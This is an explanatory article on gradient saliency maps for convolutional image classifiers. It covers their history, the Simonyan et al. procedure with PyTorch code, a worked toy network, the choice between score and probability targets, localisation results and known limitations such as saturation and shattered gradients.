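# Gradient saliency maps and the hidden layers of convolutional networks

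## Convolutional networks and the idea of a saliency map

A gradient saliency map is an array of numbers, one per pixel, that shows how sensitive an image classifier's output is to each pixel of a picture. Researchers compute it by differentiating the output with respect to the pixels. They use it mostly on convolutional neural networks, which became the standard tool for image recognition after one of them, AlexNet, won the ImageNet object-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. These networks output a label for the object in a picture but no explanation, and a saliency map is an attempt to recover part of the explanation from the trained network.

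### From pixels to class scores

A greyscale picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour picture is three such grids, one each for red, green and blue. The network turns these numbers into one number per class.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses a network layout typical of the time. A picture passes through five convolutional layers, then a layer of 4,096 units, then a last layer of 1,000 units, one for each kind of object in the training set.

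A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small grids of weights, say 5 by 5, that slide across the picture. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. For example, a filter with just two weights, −1 and +1, and no bias produces 0, 190, 0 when it moves along a row of pixels with the values 10, 10, 200, 200. The large value occurs where the pixels change from dark to light. The results from all positions form a new grid, called the filter's feature map or channel. The first layer in Simonyan's network has 64 filters, so it produces 64 feature maps.

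The network applies the same filter at every position, which keeps the number of weights low. A 5-by-5 filter on a greyscale picture has 25 weights, while a single unit connected to every pixel of a 100-by-100 picture has 10,000. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them until the network's outputs for labelled pictures are mostly correct.

The network then applies the ReLU, the function max(0, z), to the convolution's output, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The toy filter gives −190 on a row that runs from light to dark, and the ReLU turns this into 0, so the feature map now records only steps from dark to light. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would amount to one linear operation, and adding layers would gain nothing. At some points the network also applies max pooling, which divides each feature map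 into small blocks, often 2 by 2, and keeps only the largest value in each. This shrinks the map, and the layers above don't receive the exact position of the largest value within its block.

The second convolutional layer applies filters to the feature maps, as the first did to the pixels. Each filter extends across all 64 maps, so a unit in this layer can combine an edge from one map with a patch of colour from another. A unit's receptive field, the part of the picture that can affect it, grows with depth. With 3-by-3 filters, a first-layer unit depends on 9 pixels and a second-layer unit on 25, and pooling makes the field grow faster. The layers near the end are fully connected, meaning that every unit receives all the values from the previous layer.

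The last layer gives each class c a class score, or logit, written S_c. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The softmax function turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second score falls to 0, the first class's probability rises to 0.79, even though its own score has not changed. A class's probability therefore depends on the evidence for the other classes as well as its own, so it matters whether a researcher differentiates the score or the probability.

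### Why the layers in between are hard to read

The layers between the picture and the class scores are hidden layers, and each number computed there is a hidden unit. The training data contain only pictures and their correct labels, so they don't specify what each filter in these layers should detect. Training adjusts the filters to detect whatever helps lower the error.

In *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) explains that the result is hard to interpret because the computation is long and the inputs are pixels, which mean little individually. A model that predicts illness from age and heart rate at least has inputs that are meaningful on their own.

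The weights in the first layer apply directly to pixels, so each filter can be displayed as a small picture. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, note that these filters often look like pen strokes after training on handwritten digits and like edges after training on patches of natural scenes. The weights of a third-layer filter apply to the second layer's feature maps, so a picture of them shows nothing a person can recognise. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, similarly note that the units in the top layer are abstract, whereas the input is something people can look at. This is why researchers relate a unit back to the input image, most simply by taking the derivative of its activation with respect to each pixel.

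### Derivatives and backpropagation

A derivative is the change in an output per small change in an input. In *Neural Nets Tell Why*, a 1991 article for programmers, Klimasauskas explained the idea with an imaginary network that scores credit applications. An output below 0.5 means refusal, and one applicant gets 0.30. Raising the applicant's income by 10 percent increases the output to 0.60, while lowering it by 10 percent reduces the output to 0.15. Cutting expenses by 10 percent gives 0.40, and owning a home instead of renting gives 0.31. Klimasauskas concluded that income is the main reason for the refusal.

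His method was to run the network with one input nudged up and again with it nudged down, then divide the difference between the two outputs by the total change in the input. In the credit example, the output rises by 0.30 when the input is raised but falls by only 0.15 when it is lowered, because the network's response is curved and 10 percent is a large step. Wherever the response is smooth, the upward and downward slopes approach the same value, the derivative, as the step shrinks. The gradient is the list of derivatives of one output with respect to all the inputs.

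Nudging each input is practical for a credit form with five entries, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. At two runs per number, one map would require more than 300,000 runs of the network. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute all the exact derivatives in a single backward pass. For example, if increasing a pixel's brightness by 1 raises a hidden unit's value by 3, and increasing that hidden unit's value by 1 raises the class score by 2, then increasing the pixel's brightness by 1 raises the class score by 6. If the pixel affects the score through several hidden units, its total effect is the sum of the products for each one.

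The backward pass starts at the class score and moves towards the image one layer at a time. At a convolution, it multiplies the derivative by the filter's weights. At a ReLU, it multiplies by 1 if the ReLU's input was positive and by 0 otherwise. At a max-pooling step, it passes the derivative only to the position that held the largest value. The pass also produces the derivative of the score with respect to every hidden unit along the way, without extra computation.

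Training uses the same backward sweep to compute the derivatives of the error with respect to the weights, which the training program then uses to adjust the weights. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the sweep continues back to the picture.

### Two kinds of saliency map

The term "saliency map" has an older use in the study of vision. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, defined it as a map of how conspicuous each place in the visual field is, used to guide attention from place to place. Their model builds on an earlier proposal by Koch and Shimon Ullman. It computes 42 feature maps from a picture (6 for contrast in brightness, 12 for colour and 24 for the orientation of edges), gives more weight to maps with a few strong peaks than to maps with many similar ones, and adds the maps together. In one street scene,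 it selected an orange telephone box first because of its colour. The model has no classifier or list of classes, and its designers set the filters themselves. Its modern successors are deep networks that learn from recordings of where people's eyes came to rest (*A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, 2026).

A gradient saliency map describes a particular output of a particular model. Changing the class from "dog" to "ball" changes the map, even though the picture and its conspicuous parts stay the same. Researchers can use eye tracking to test a map of the conspicuous parts of a picture, but to test a map of what a classifier depends on, they have to alter the pixels or the network and observe how the output changes.

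Some authors conflate the two senses of saliency. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) cites the definition by Itti and colleagues and infers that saliency maps help find the pixels that contribute most to a network's categorisation. This does not follow, because a classifier can depend on a dull patch of background that no viewer would look at.

Comparing saliency maps with human gaze is still reasonable, provided one remembers what the comparison measures. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on images of birds, chest X-rays and facial expressions without using gaze data, then compared the models' saliency maps with eye-tracking heatmaps for the same images. They treat human gaze as the ground truth, which suits their question of how closely a network's evidence resembles a person's, but it would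 be the wrong standard for judging a map's accuracy. If a network bases its diagnosis on a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray, a correct map would highlight the stamp and score badly against a radiologist's gaze.

### Where the method came from

Researchers studied what a network's output depends on before deep learning. In the early 1990s, several engineers calculated the derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs, an approach called sensitivity analysis. Hashem (1992), in *Sensitivity analysis for feedforward artificial neural networks with differentiable activation functions*, gave expressions for first and second derivatives. Fu and Chen (1993) derived the full matrix of output-to-input derivatives and used it to study how well a network generalises and corrects errors. Others wanted to know which inputs they could discard. *NeuralSens* (2020) lists such work from 1994 and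 1995 and describes the usual procedure, which evaluates the derivatives over a whole dataset, so the results apply to the model and its data in general. Montavon and colleagues report that researchers in medicine, ecology and chemistry also used sensitivity analysis before anyone used it to explain deep image classifiers.

The name "saliency map" appeared in this line of work in 1995, but for a different quantity. In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) trained small networks on PET scans, which are three-dimensional images of brain activity. One network predicted how fast a person was moving their eyes, and another predicted whether the person was tapping their fingers or resting. Each task had 64 scans from eight people. The researchers defined the saliency of a point in the brain as the increase in the network's training error when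 that point is removed from the input. They took the word from Optimal Brain Damage, a method for finding weights that a network can do without. Measuring the increase exactly would require retraining the network after each removal. Because the scans had 34,863 points, they instead approximated it using derivatives of the error.

The resulting maps highlighted the visual cortex for eye movements and the primary sensory-motor cortex for finger movements, which both make anatomical sense. But Mørch and colleagues obtained one map per trained network by summing over all the scans, so the map doesn't explain the network's output for a single scan.

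In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) criticized the neural-network literature for taking only an "ensemble view" of which inputs matter. They proposed explaining a single classification by the gradient of the class probability at that data point. In one example, they trained a Gaussian process classifier, not a neural network, to predict whether a compound causes mutations. Chemical groups called epoxides generally make this more likely, and the gradient for the epoxide feature was positive for almost all non-steroid compounds that contained one. For steroids it was just below zero, an exception that an average over all compounds would have hidden. The negative gradient agrees with the known fact that epoxides do not have this effect in steroids.

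The complaint about earlier work was somewhat too broad. Klimasauskas had already nudged the inputs for one applicant at a time. He had also warned that the result held only for those inputs, and that home ownership might be the deciding factor for another applicant.

At about the same time, Erhan and colleagues took the gradient of a hidden unit's activation, instead of an output, with respect to the image. They started from random noise and repeatedly moved the image a small step in the direction that raised the unit's activation, until the activation stopped growing. The result was a synthetic image of what activates the unit most. Their networks were not convolutional, and their images were at most 28 by 28 pixels.

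In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied both approaches to a large convolutional network that classified photographs, and credited both predecessors. They synthesised a picture for each class, as Erhan had done, and ranked the pixels of a given photograph by the gradient of the class score. The second method produces what is now called a gradient saliency map.

### Three labels

Surveys label this method local and model-agnostic, and researchers also apply it to hidden layers. Each of these descriptions is ambiguous. "Local" usually means that the explanation covers one prediction, but a derivative is also local in a narrower sense, because it describes only very small changes around the given picture. Klimasauskas saw the effect of this in his own test network, where the output was sensitive to an input near the border between two answers but barely sensitive to that input farther from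 the border. He cautioned that an input with a derivative near zero may still be important.

Researchers disagree about what "model-agnostic" means. Stefani and colleagues reserve the term for methods that treat the model as a black box, and they consider the use of gradients one sign that a method is model-specific. Baehrens and colleagues, however, proposed their gradients as a way to explain any classifier. When a classifier did not output probabilities, they fitted a second, differentiable model to imitate it.

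Bau treats salience mapping, which relates the input directly to the output, as a separate problem from interpreting individual neurons inside the network. Derivatives can be used for both. *NNVA* (2019), which describes a tool for exploring a simulation of yeast cells, uses one network to compute how sensitive both its outputs and its hidden activations are to the inputs. For a hidden unit, one can take the derivative of the unit with respect to the pixels or the derivative of the class score with respect to the unit. These measure different things, since a unit can react strongly to part of a picture and have no influence on the class score.

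## Computing the map from the gradient of a class score

The procedure that Simonyan and colleagues published in 2013 takes a trained classifier, a picture I₀ and a class c, and ranks the picture's pixels by their influence on the class score S_c. They motivated it with the simplest possible classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

S_c(I) = w · I + b

The size of each weight in w shows how much its pixel matters to the class. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum of the pixels, but near I₀ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that sum are the derivatives of the score:

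w = ∂S_c/∂I, taken at I = I₀

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which holds only for small changes to the picture. Within that range, the pixels with the largest derivatives need the least change to move the score by a given amount. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object.

### The steps, the code and the cost

1. Run the picture forward through the network and store the values at each layer.
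2. Choose a class c. Simonyan and colleagues displayed maps for the class with the highest score, but any of the 1,000 classes would do.
3. Set the derivative at S_c to 1 and at every other score to 0, and run the backward pass down to the pixels. The result is w, which has one entry per pixel and colour.
4. Take the absolute value of each entry.
5. At each pixel, keep the largest of the three values for red, green and blue. A greyscale picture needs no such step.

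As a formula, the map's value at row i and column j is

M_ij = max over colours k of |w_ijk|

Fleuret, in *Visualizing the processing in the input*, a set of lecture slides, gives the core of this procedure in PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library. With the last two steps added, it reads:

```python
image.requires_grad_()            # shape: 1 x 3 x height x width
scores = model(image)             # class scores, before the softmax
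w, = torch.autograd.grad(scores[0, c], image)
saliency = w.abs().amax(dim=1)    # largest of the three colours
```

The first line makes PyTorch record the calculation so that it can differentiate with respect to the image. The third line runs the backward pass without changing the derivatives that PyTorch stores for the weights during training. If the model's last layer is a softmax, the same four lines run without an error but return the gradient of a probability instead of a score.

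Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass. Fleuret contrasts this with occlusion, which covers a patch of the picture, measures how far the output changes, and repeats this for every position of the patch. His examples move a 32 by 32 pixel patch two pixels at a time, which takes 97 × 97 = 9,409 forward passes on a 224 by 224 pixel picture. Each map in the 2013 paper took ten forward and ten backward passes, because Simonyan and colleagues computed maps for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each picture and averaged them.

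### A network small enough to check by hand

This example uses a picture of four pixels in a row, x = (1, 2, 0, 1), and two filters, A = (1, −1) and B = (1, 1). Each filter slides along the row without being reversed. In mathematics, convolution reverses the filter first, but Jiang and Zavala (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Nets in Chemical Engineering*, note that packages such as PyTorch skip this step. The row has no padding (zeros added at its ends), so each two-weight filter fits in three positions.

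| Stage | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | (−1, 2, −1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| ReLU | (0, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 1) |
| Maximum over positions | a = 2 | b = 3 |

The last layer computes two class scores, S = 3a + b = 9 and T = a + b = 5. The softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.982 and 0.018, so the network predicts the first class.

Simonyan and colleagues write the backward rules in symbols, with X for a layer's input, Y for its output and f for the number to differentiate, which is S in this case:

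- Convolution with filter K: ∂f/∂X is ∂f/∂Y convolved with the flipped filter.
- ReLU: ∂f/∂X = ∂f/∂Y where X > 0, and 0 elsewhere.
- Max pooling: ∂f/∂X = ∂f/∂Y at the position that held the maximum, and 0 at the other positions.

Since S = 3a + b, the derivative of S is 3 with respect to a and 1 with respect to b. Max pooling passes the 3 back to the middle position of A's feature map, where the value 2 came from, and the 1 back to the first position of B's. The derivatives are therefore (0, 3, 0) for A's map and (1, 0, 0) for B's. The ReLU's inputs at these two positions were 2 and 3, both positive, so both derivatives pass through it unchanged.

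The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example in which the ReLU blocks three of four derivatives. The inputs are 1, 0, −1 and −10, the derivatives arriving from above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1, and only the 0.4 passes through. The ReLU has a corner at 0 and so has no derivative there, but Jiang and Zavala note that software uses 0 as the derivative. Some later methods differ from the plain gradient map only in how they treat the ReLU.

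At the convolution, each derivative returns to the pixels its filter covered, multiplied by the filter's weights. The middle position of A covered pixels 2 and 3 with the weights 1 and −1, which gives (0, 3, −3, 0). The first position of B covered pixels 1 and 2 with weights of 1, which gives (1, 1, 0, 0). Pixel 2 belongs to both patches, so its two derivatives add up:

∂S/∂x = (1, 4, −3, 0)

The flipped filter in the rule for convolution produces the same numbers. Sliding (−1, 1) along (0, 3, 0), with a zero added at each end, gives (0, 3, −3, 0).

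The saliency map is the absolute value of the gradient, (1, 4, 3, 0). If pixel 2 increases from 2 to 2.1, a becomes 2.1, b becomes 3.1 and S rises by 0.4 to 9.4. The rise is four times the change in the pixel, which matches the map's largest entry. Pixel 4 has a value of zero because neither filter had its maximum in its last position, even though both filters covered the pixel there.

### What the absolute value discards

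Filter A detects a step from bright to dark, so the score rises if pixel 2 becomes brighter or pixel 3 becomes darker. The gradient is therefore positive at pixel 2 (+4) and negative at pixel 3 (−3). The map (1, 4, 3, 0) drops these signs, so it shows that both sides of the step matter but not which side should be bright.

The map also doesn't show how changes to several pixels combine. Brightening all four pixels by 0.1 raises S by only 0.2, because the effect of pixel 3 cancels most of the others. Multiplying the sum of the map's values by 0.1 would give a change of 0.8.

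A pixel with a negative derivative can still support the class. Pixel 3 does, because its darkness is half of the step that filter A detects for class S. Fleuret reproduces a page by Smilkov and colleagues (2017) that makes a similar point about a ball. The gradient would be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background, though both are balls. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, the large collection of photographs used in most of this research. For the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, which are always white, they considered the sign informative because a positive gradient there does indicate support for the class.

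*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also found that gradient methods consistently depend on taking absolute values. *Saliency Maps* offers the alternative of showing positive and negative values separately. The absolute value is probably better for questions about location, but someone who wants to know how to alter the picture needs the signs.

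Taking the maximum over colours is another choice that can change the ranking of pixels. Suppose one pixel has the derivatives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for red, green and blue, and another has 0.4 for all three. The maximum ranks the first pixel higher (0.5 against 0.4). Fleuret's code for a related method adds up the absolute values instead, which ranks the second pixel higher (1.2 against 0.8). Jiang and Zavala, whose inputs may have channels for quantities such as temperature or concentration, point out that a separate map for each channel may have physical meaning.

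Even the colour scale affects what a viewer sees. Smilkov and colleagues note that a few pixels typically have much higher gradients than average. Unless the program caps these values, they take up most of the brightness range and the rest of the map looks almost black.

### Score, probability or loss

Simonyan and colleagues computed their saliency maps by differentiating the class score rather than the class probability. They explained this choice when describing their other method, which synthesises a picture of a class. A program can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, without making the picture look more like that class. When they tried maximising the probability, the pictures were less clear.

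The two targets can disagree about which pixels matter. The derivative of a class's probability with respect to a pixel x is

∂P_c/∂x = P_c Σ_k P_k (∂S_c/∂x − ∂S_k/∂x)

so it depends on how the class's score changes relative to the others. In the small network, the gradient of T is (1, 2, −1, 0). Subtracting it from the gradient of S leaves (0, 2, −2, 0), and multiplying by 0.982 × 0.018 gives about (0, 0.035, −0.035, 0). Pixel 1 has dropped out. Brightening it raises S and T equally, and the softmax depends only on the difference between them.

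*Saliency Maps* explains a positive gradient as meaning that a brighter pixel would raise the predicted probability. That is true of a probability's gradient, but not always of a score's. Pixel 1 has a positive derivative in the gradient of the score but no effect on the probability. If a pixel raised T more than S, brightening it would make class S less probable, even though the derivative of S is positive.

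In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive the general result that an input that raises all scores at the same rate has no influence on any probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding formula for Grad-CAM, a later method that weights the feature maps of a hidden layer by gradients. In Grad-CAM, the map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the map for the chosen class and the maps for the others. A region that supports another class can show up in the map for a score, and the subtraction removes it. In one of the paper's pictures, the map for the probability no longer highlights a boxer dog.

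Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turn this into a more serious objection. Adding the same function of the picture to every class score leaves the probabilities and decisions unchanged for every picture, but it changes the gradient of each score by the gradient of the added function. In the small network, adding ten times pixel 4 to both scores makes S = 19 and T = 15. The difference is still 4, but the map for S is now (1, 4, 3, 10), and its brightest pixel, pixel 4, has no effect on the decision.

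The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs could therefore produce networks that behave identically around a picture but have very different score maps.

Ordinary training produces score maps with recognisable structure, even though the loss does not require it. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that this happens because each class score also acts as an implicit model of how likely a picture is among pictures of that class. The gradient of the score would then show what would make the picture more typical of the class, rather than what separates that class from the others. If they are right, a score map may outline a dog well and still be a poor guide to why the network chose one breed over another.

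When the network is nearly certain, the gradient of the probability is close to zero. In the small network, the factor 0.982 × 0.018 shrinks the gradient to less than a fiftieth of the difference between the score gradients. If the scores differed by 20 instead of 4, the factor would be about two billionths. Rescaling the map for display can undo this until rounding errors become significant, but then the brightness of maps from different pictures can't be compared.

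Lerma and Lucas conclude that methods prone to vanishing gradients may work better with class scores, while methods that average gradients over a series of images between a baseline and the input may work better with probabilities. They also suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third target, but in their preliminary tests it rarely gave a noticeably different map.

A fourth candidate is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Jiang and Zavala define the saliency map as the absolute gradient of the loss. *Saliency Maps* first describes the method the same way, but then gives a formula with the class score, as if the two were the same. Unlike the class score, the loss requires a correct label. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log P of the correct class. The table shows what each target gives in the small network.

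| Target | Gradient for pixels 1 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Score S | (1, 4, −3, 0) |
| Probability of S | (0, 0.035, −0.035, 0) |
| Log-probability of S | (0, 0.036, −0.036, 0) |
| Loss if S is the correct label | (0, −0.036, 0.036, 0) |
| Loss if T is the correct label | (0, 1.96, −1.96, 0) |

When the loss uses S as its label, its gradient is the log-probability gradient with the signs reversed. The maps for the probability, the log-probability and the loss are then identical after taking absolute values and rescaling. Lerma and Lucas's equations imply this for any number of classes. Of these targets, only the score gives a map with a different pattern.

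The size of the loss gradient depends on how wrong the network is. It is about 55 times larger when the label is T, because the network assigns that class a probability of only 0.018. For a network that predicts a single quantity and trains on the squared error, the loss gradient equals the prediction error times the gradient of the output. A perfect prediction would therefore give a blank map, even though the output still depends on the input. This makes the loss gradient better for finding what would reduce the error than for finding what the output depends on.

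*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* says that researchers still debate whether to use scores or probabilities, and that most methods use scores. In the backdoor-based benchmark, the results of gradient methods varied considerably between the two, and scores were better for localisation. This fits the theory that evidence for several classes at once, such as fur for many breeds of dog, helps to locate the animal but cancels out when the network distinguishes between breeds. A published map is hard to interpret unless its makers state whether they differentiated the score or the probability.

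### The localisation test of 2013

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether their maps locate objects by entering them in the 2013 ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC-2013). According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, a program may submit five guesses per picture, each with a class and a box. The picture counts as solved if one guess has the right class and a box that fits an object of that class. A box fits if the area it shares with the object's true box is more than half the area the two cover together. For example, two equal boxes 100 pixels wide pass if one lies 30 pixels to the side of the other (70/130 = 0.54) and fail at 40 pixels (60/140 = 0.43).

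Simonyan and colleagues expected a saliency map to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's head. To get a box around the whole object, they used the map as a starting point for GraphCut, an existing program that divides a picture into foreground and background by colour. They took the brightest 5 percent of the map's pixels as examples of the object's colours and the darkest 30 percent as examples of the background's. GraphCut then assigned every pixel to the foreground or the background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. They did this for each of the five highest-scoring classes.

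The method failed on 46.4 percent of the test pictures. The winner, which Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues (2013) described in *OverFeat*, failed on 29.9 percent. Sermanet and colleagues used boxes drawn by people to train part of their network to output box coordinates directly. Simonyan and colleagues trained theirs only on class labels, which is why researchers call this kind of localisation weakly supervised. Their method still had a lower error than the Oxford group's own entry from the previous year, which failed on 50.0 percent and had used boxes in training but relied on older image features. The organisers' 99.9 percent confidence intervals for the two Oxford results, 45.9 to 47.0 and 49.5 to 50.6, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

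These error rates count wrong classes as well as wrong boxes. The organisers list a classification error of 15.2 percent for the Oxford group in 2013 and 14.2 percent for OverFeat. If each group used the same class guesses in both contests, Oxford's box was right for about 63 percent of the pictures it had classified correctly, and OverFeat's for about 82 percent. Part of OverFeat's advantage came from combining predictions from many positions and scales. With a single central crop, its localisation error on the validation pictures was 40 percent.

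Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, later tried gradient maps with three other networks. The localisation error on the validation set was 52.6 percent with AlexNet, 51.5 with VGGnet and 50.6 with GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet localised only slightly better than AlexNet, although its classification error was much lower, at 11.3 percent against 19.5. Their own method, class activation mapping, builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, and it reduced the localisation error to 43.0 percent with a modified GoogLeNet. On the test set, its error was 42.9 percent, or 37.1 percent with hand-tuned box selection, compared with 46.4 for the 2013 gradient maps.

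The 2013 result is good evidence that a network trained only on labels contains information about where objects are, and that the gradient of a class score recovers some of it. It is less clear how much of the success is due to the map. GraphCut needs only a few well-placed pixels and can fill in the rest of an object if its colour is distinctive. Sermanet and colleagues note that most of these photographs show a roughly centred object that fills much of the frame, so a large box in the middle would often be right. Simonyan and colleagues reported no comparison with such a box or with GraphCut started from the centre, and they did not explain how they chose the 5 and 30 percent thresholds.

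Thresholds of this kind can matter a great deal. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) compared class activation mapping with five later methods that had reported large improvements over it. The improvements largely disappeared once every method was tuned on the same number of pictures with boxes and used its own best threshold. The paper did not test gradient maps. Localisation on ImageNet pictures nevertheless remains a common way to compare map methods. *Region-CAM* (2025) uses it to argue for a new method, and notes that the results depend on the threshold.

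Choe and colleagues also show why a good explanation can fail a localisation test. Suppose that most pictures of ducks contain water and few show the ducks' feet. Water is then better evidence for the label "duck" than feet are, and a map that correctly ranks each patch by its evidence will rank the water above the feet, so no threshold can include all of the duck and exclude the water. The box would be wrong even though the map accurately showed what the network had learned.

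A box can also fit the duck exactly whether the network responds to the shape of the bill, the colour of the feathers or the outline against the water, and the contest gave all three cases the same mark.

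## What "local" means

A plain gradient map is local in two senses. It explains the output for one picture, and it describes only how that output responds to very small changes in the picture. Occlusion is local only in the first sense, because covering a patch is a large change.

A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. The synthetic class image, the other method in the 2013 paper by Simonyan and colleagues, is an example. It is the picture I that maximises

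S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ determines how strongly the search avoids extreme values. The search starts from a picture of zeros, which stands for the average training picture because the researchers had subtracted that average before training. No photograph enters the calculation.

For class S in the small network, with λ = 0.5, the pictures (1, 4, −3, 0) and (0, 1, 4, −3) tie for the maximum. Both score 26, and in both a bright pixel comes just before a dark one. They show that class S depends on a step from bright to dark, and that the step can be in more than one place. The saliency map for the picture (1, 2, 0, 1) shows where the step is in that picture.

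### How far the slope holds

The first-order Taylor approximation behind the map follows from the definition of a derivative. If one pixel changes by h, the score changes by the derivative times h, plus an error that becomes negligible compared with h as h shrinks. If all the pixels change at once, by amounts d_1, d_2 and so on, one can follow the score along the straight line from the old picture x to the new picture x + d. By the chain rule, the slope at the start of that line is the sum of each pixel's derivative times its change. Extending the slope over the whole line gives

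S(x + d) ≈ S(x) + Σ_i d_i ∂S/∂x_i

For the small network this is S ≈ 9 + d_1 + 4d_2 − 3d_3.

In a ReLU network, the approximation is exact up to a certain distance. As long as no ReLU switches on or off and no max-pooling step selects a different position, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. These changes divide the space of all possible pictures into regions, each with its own weighted sum. The gradient is constant within a region and can jump at its border.

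The table shows what happens when pixel 2 of the example picture gets darker while the other pixels stay the same.

| Pixel 2 | Actual S | S from the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 |

The two columns agree until pixel 2 reaches 0.5. Below that, the drop from pixel 1 to pixel 2 is larger than the drop from pixel 2 to pixel 3, so filter A's maximum moves from its middle position to its first. The gradient changes from (1, 4, −3, 0) to (4, −2, 0, 0), so darkening pixel 2 now raises the score. The slope for pixel 2 has changed by 6 and the remaining distance is 0.5, so the error in the last row is 6 × 0.5 = 3.

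Some switches don't change the slope. For example, one of filter A's ReLUs turns on when pixel 2 falls below 1, but max pooling discards its output until pixel 2 falls to 0.5.

The saliency map doesn't show how far away the next change of slope is. In this example it is three quarters of the way to black, but in a deep network it can be much closer.

### From a large gradient to an important pixel

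People usually read the brightest pixels of a saliency map as the most important ones. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The score has a large derivative with respect to this pixel.
2. A small change to this pixel therefore changes the score more than an equal change to most other pixels.
3. A large change, such as turning the pixel black, also changes the score more.
4. A pixel that changes the score a lot when it turns black contributed a lot to the score.

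The claim about small changes follows from the definition of a derivative, but the one about large changes holds only if the slope stays roughly the same, and often it doesn't. In the small network, turning pixel 2 black should lower the score by 8 according to its derivative, but the score drops by only 5. Pixel 3 has the second-largest value in the map, but it is already black, so turning it black changes nothing.

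Even if the slope never changes, a large derivative does not imply a large contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2

The second investment has the larger derivative, so the next dollar would earn more there. But if someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first yields 105,000 dollars and the second only 10,000. Multiplying each derivative by the amount invested gives how much of the final capital came from each investment.

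The reverse inference, from a small gradient to an unimportant pixel, can fail completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would mark the input as irrelevant, although only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation. It can occur in an image classifier when a picture contains so much evidence for a feature that slightly weaker evidence would produce the same output.

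Sundararajan and colleagues turned the example into a requirement they call Sensitivity(a), which plain gradients violate. If an input and a baseline differ in a single feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution.

The zero gradient at x = 2 correctly shows that a slight change in x would not change the output. It is a defect only when used to explain why the output is 1 rather than 0. That explanation requires a baseline for comparison, here x = 0, where the output would have been 0.

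### Noisy gradients

Plain gradient maps of deep networks usually look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over regions where a person sees nothing relevant. One possible cause is that the gradient changes abruptly between nearly identical pictures.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how similar a network's gradients are at different inputs. They built networks with one input number, one output number and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, and calculated the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and its value at one input was almost useless for predicting its value at the next.

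Balduzzi and colleagues explain this by counting active paths, the paths from input to output on which every unit is active, because only these contribute to the derivative. They assume that a typical input activates half the units in each layer, and that a quarter of the units are active for both of two typical inputs. Half of the units active for one input are then also active for the other, so the two inputs share only a fraction 1/2^L of their active paths through L layers. With random weights, different paths contribute unrelated amounts, so only the shared paths make the two gradients similar. The correlation between the gradients is therefore 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

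Residual networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L, when these networks also rescale the values in each layer. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same contrast in convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. In the 50-layer network without skip connections, the gradients for different pictures had lost nearly all the structure visible with two layers.

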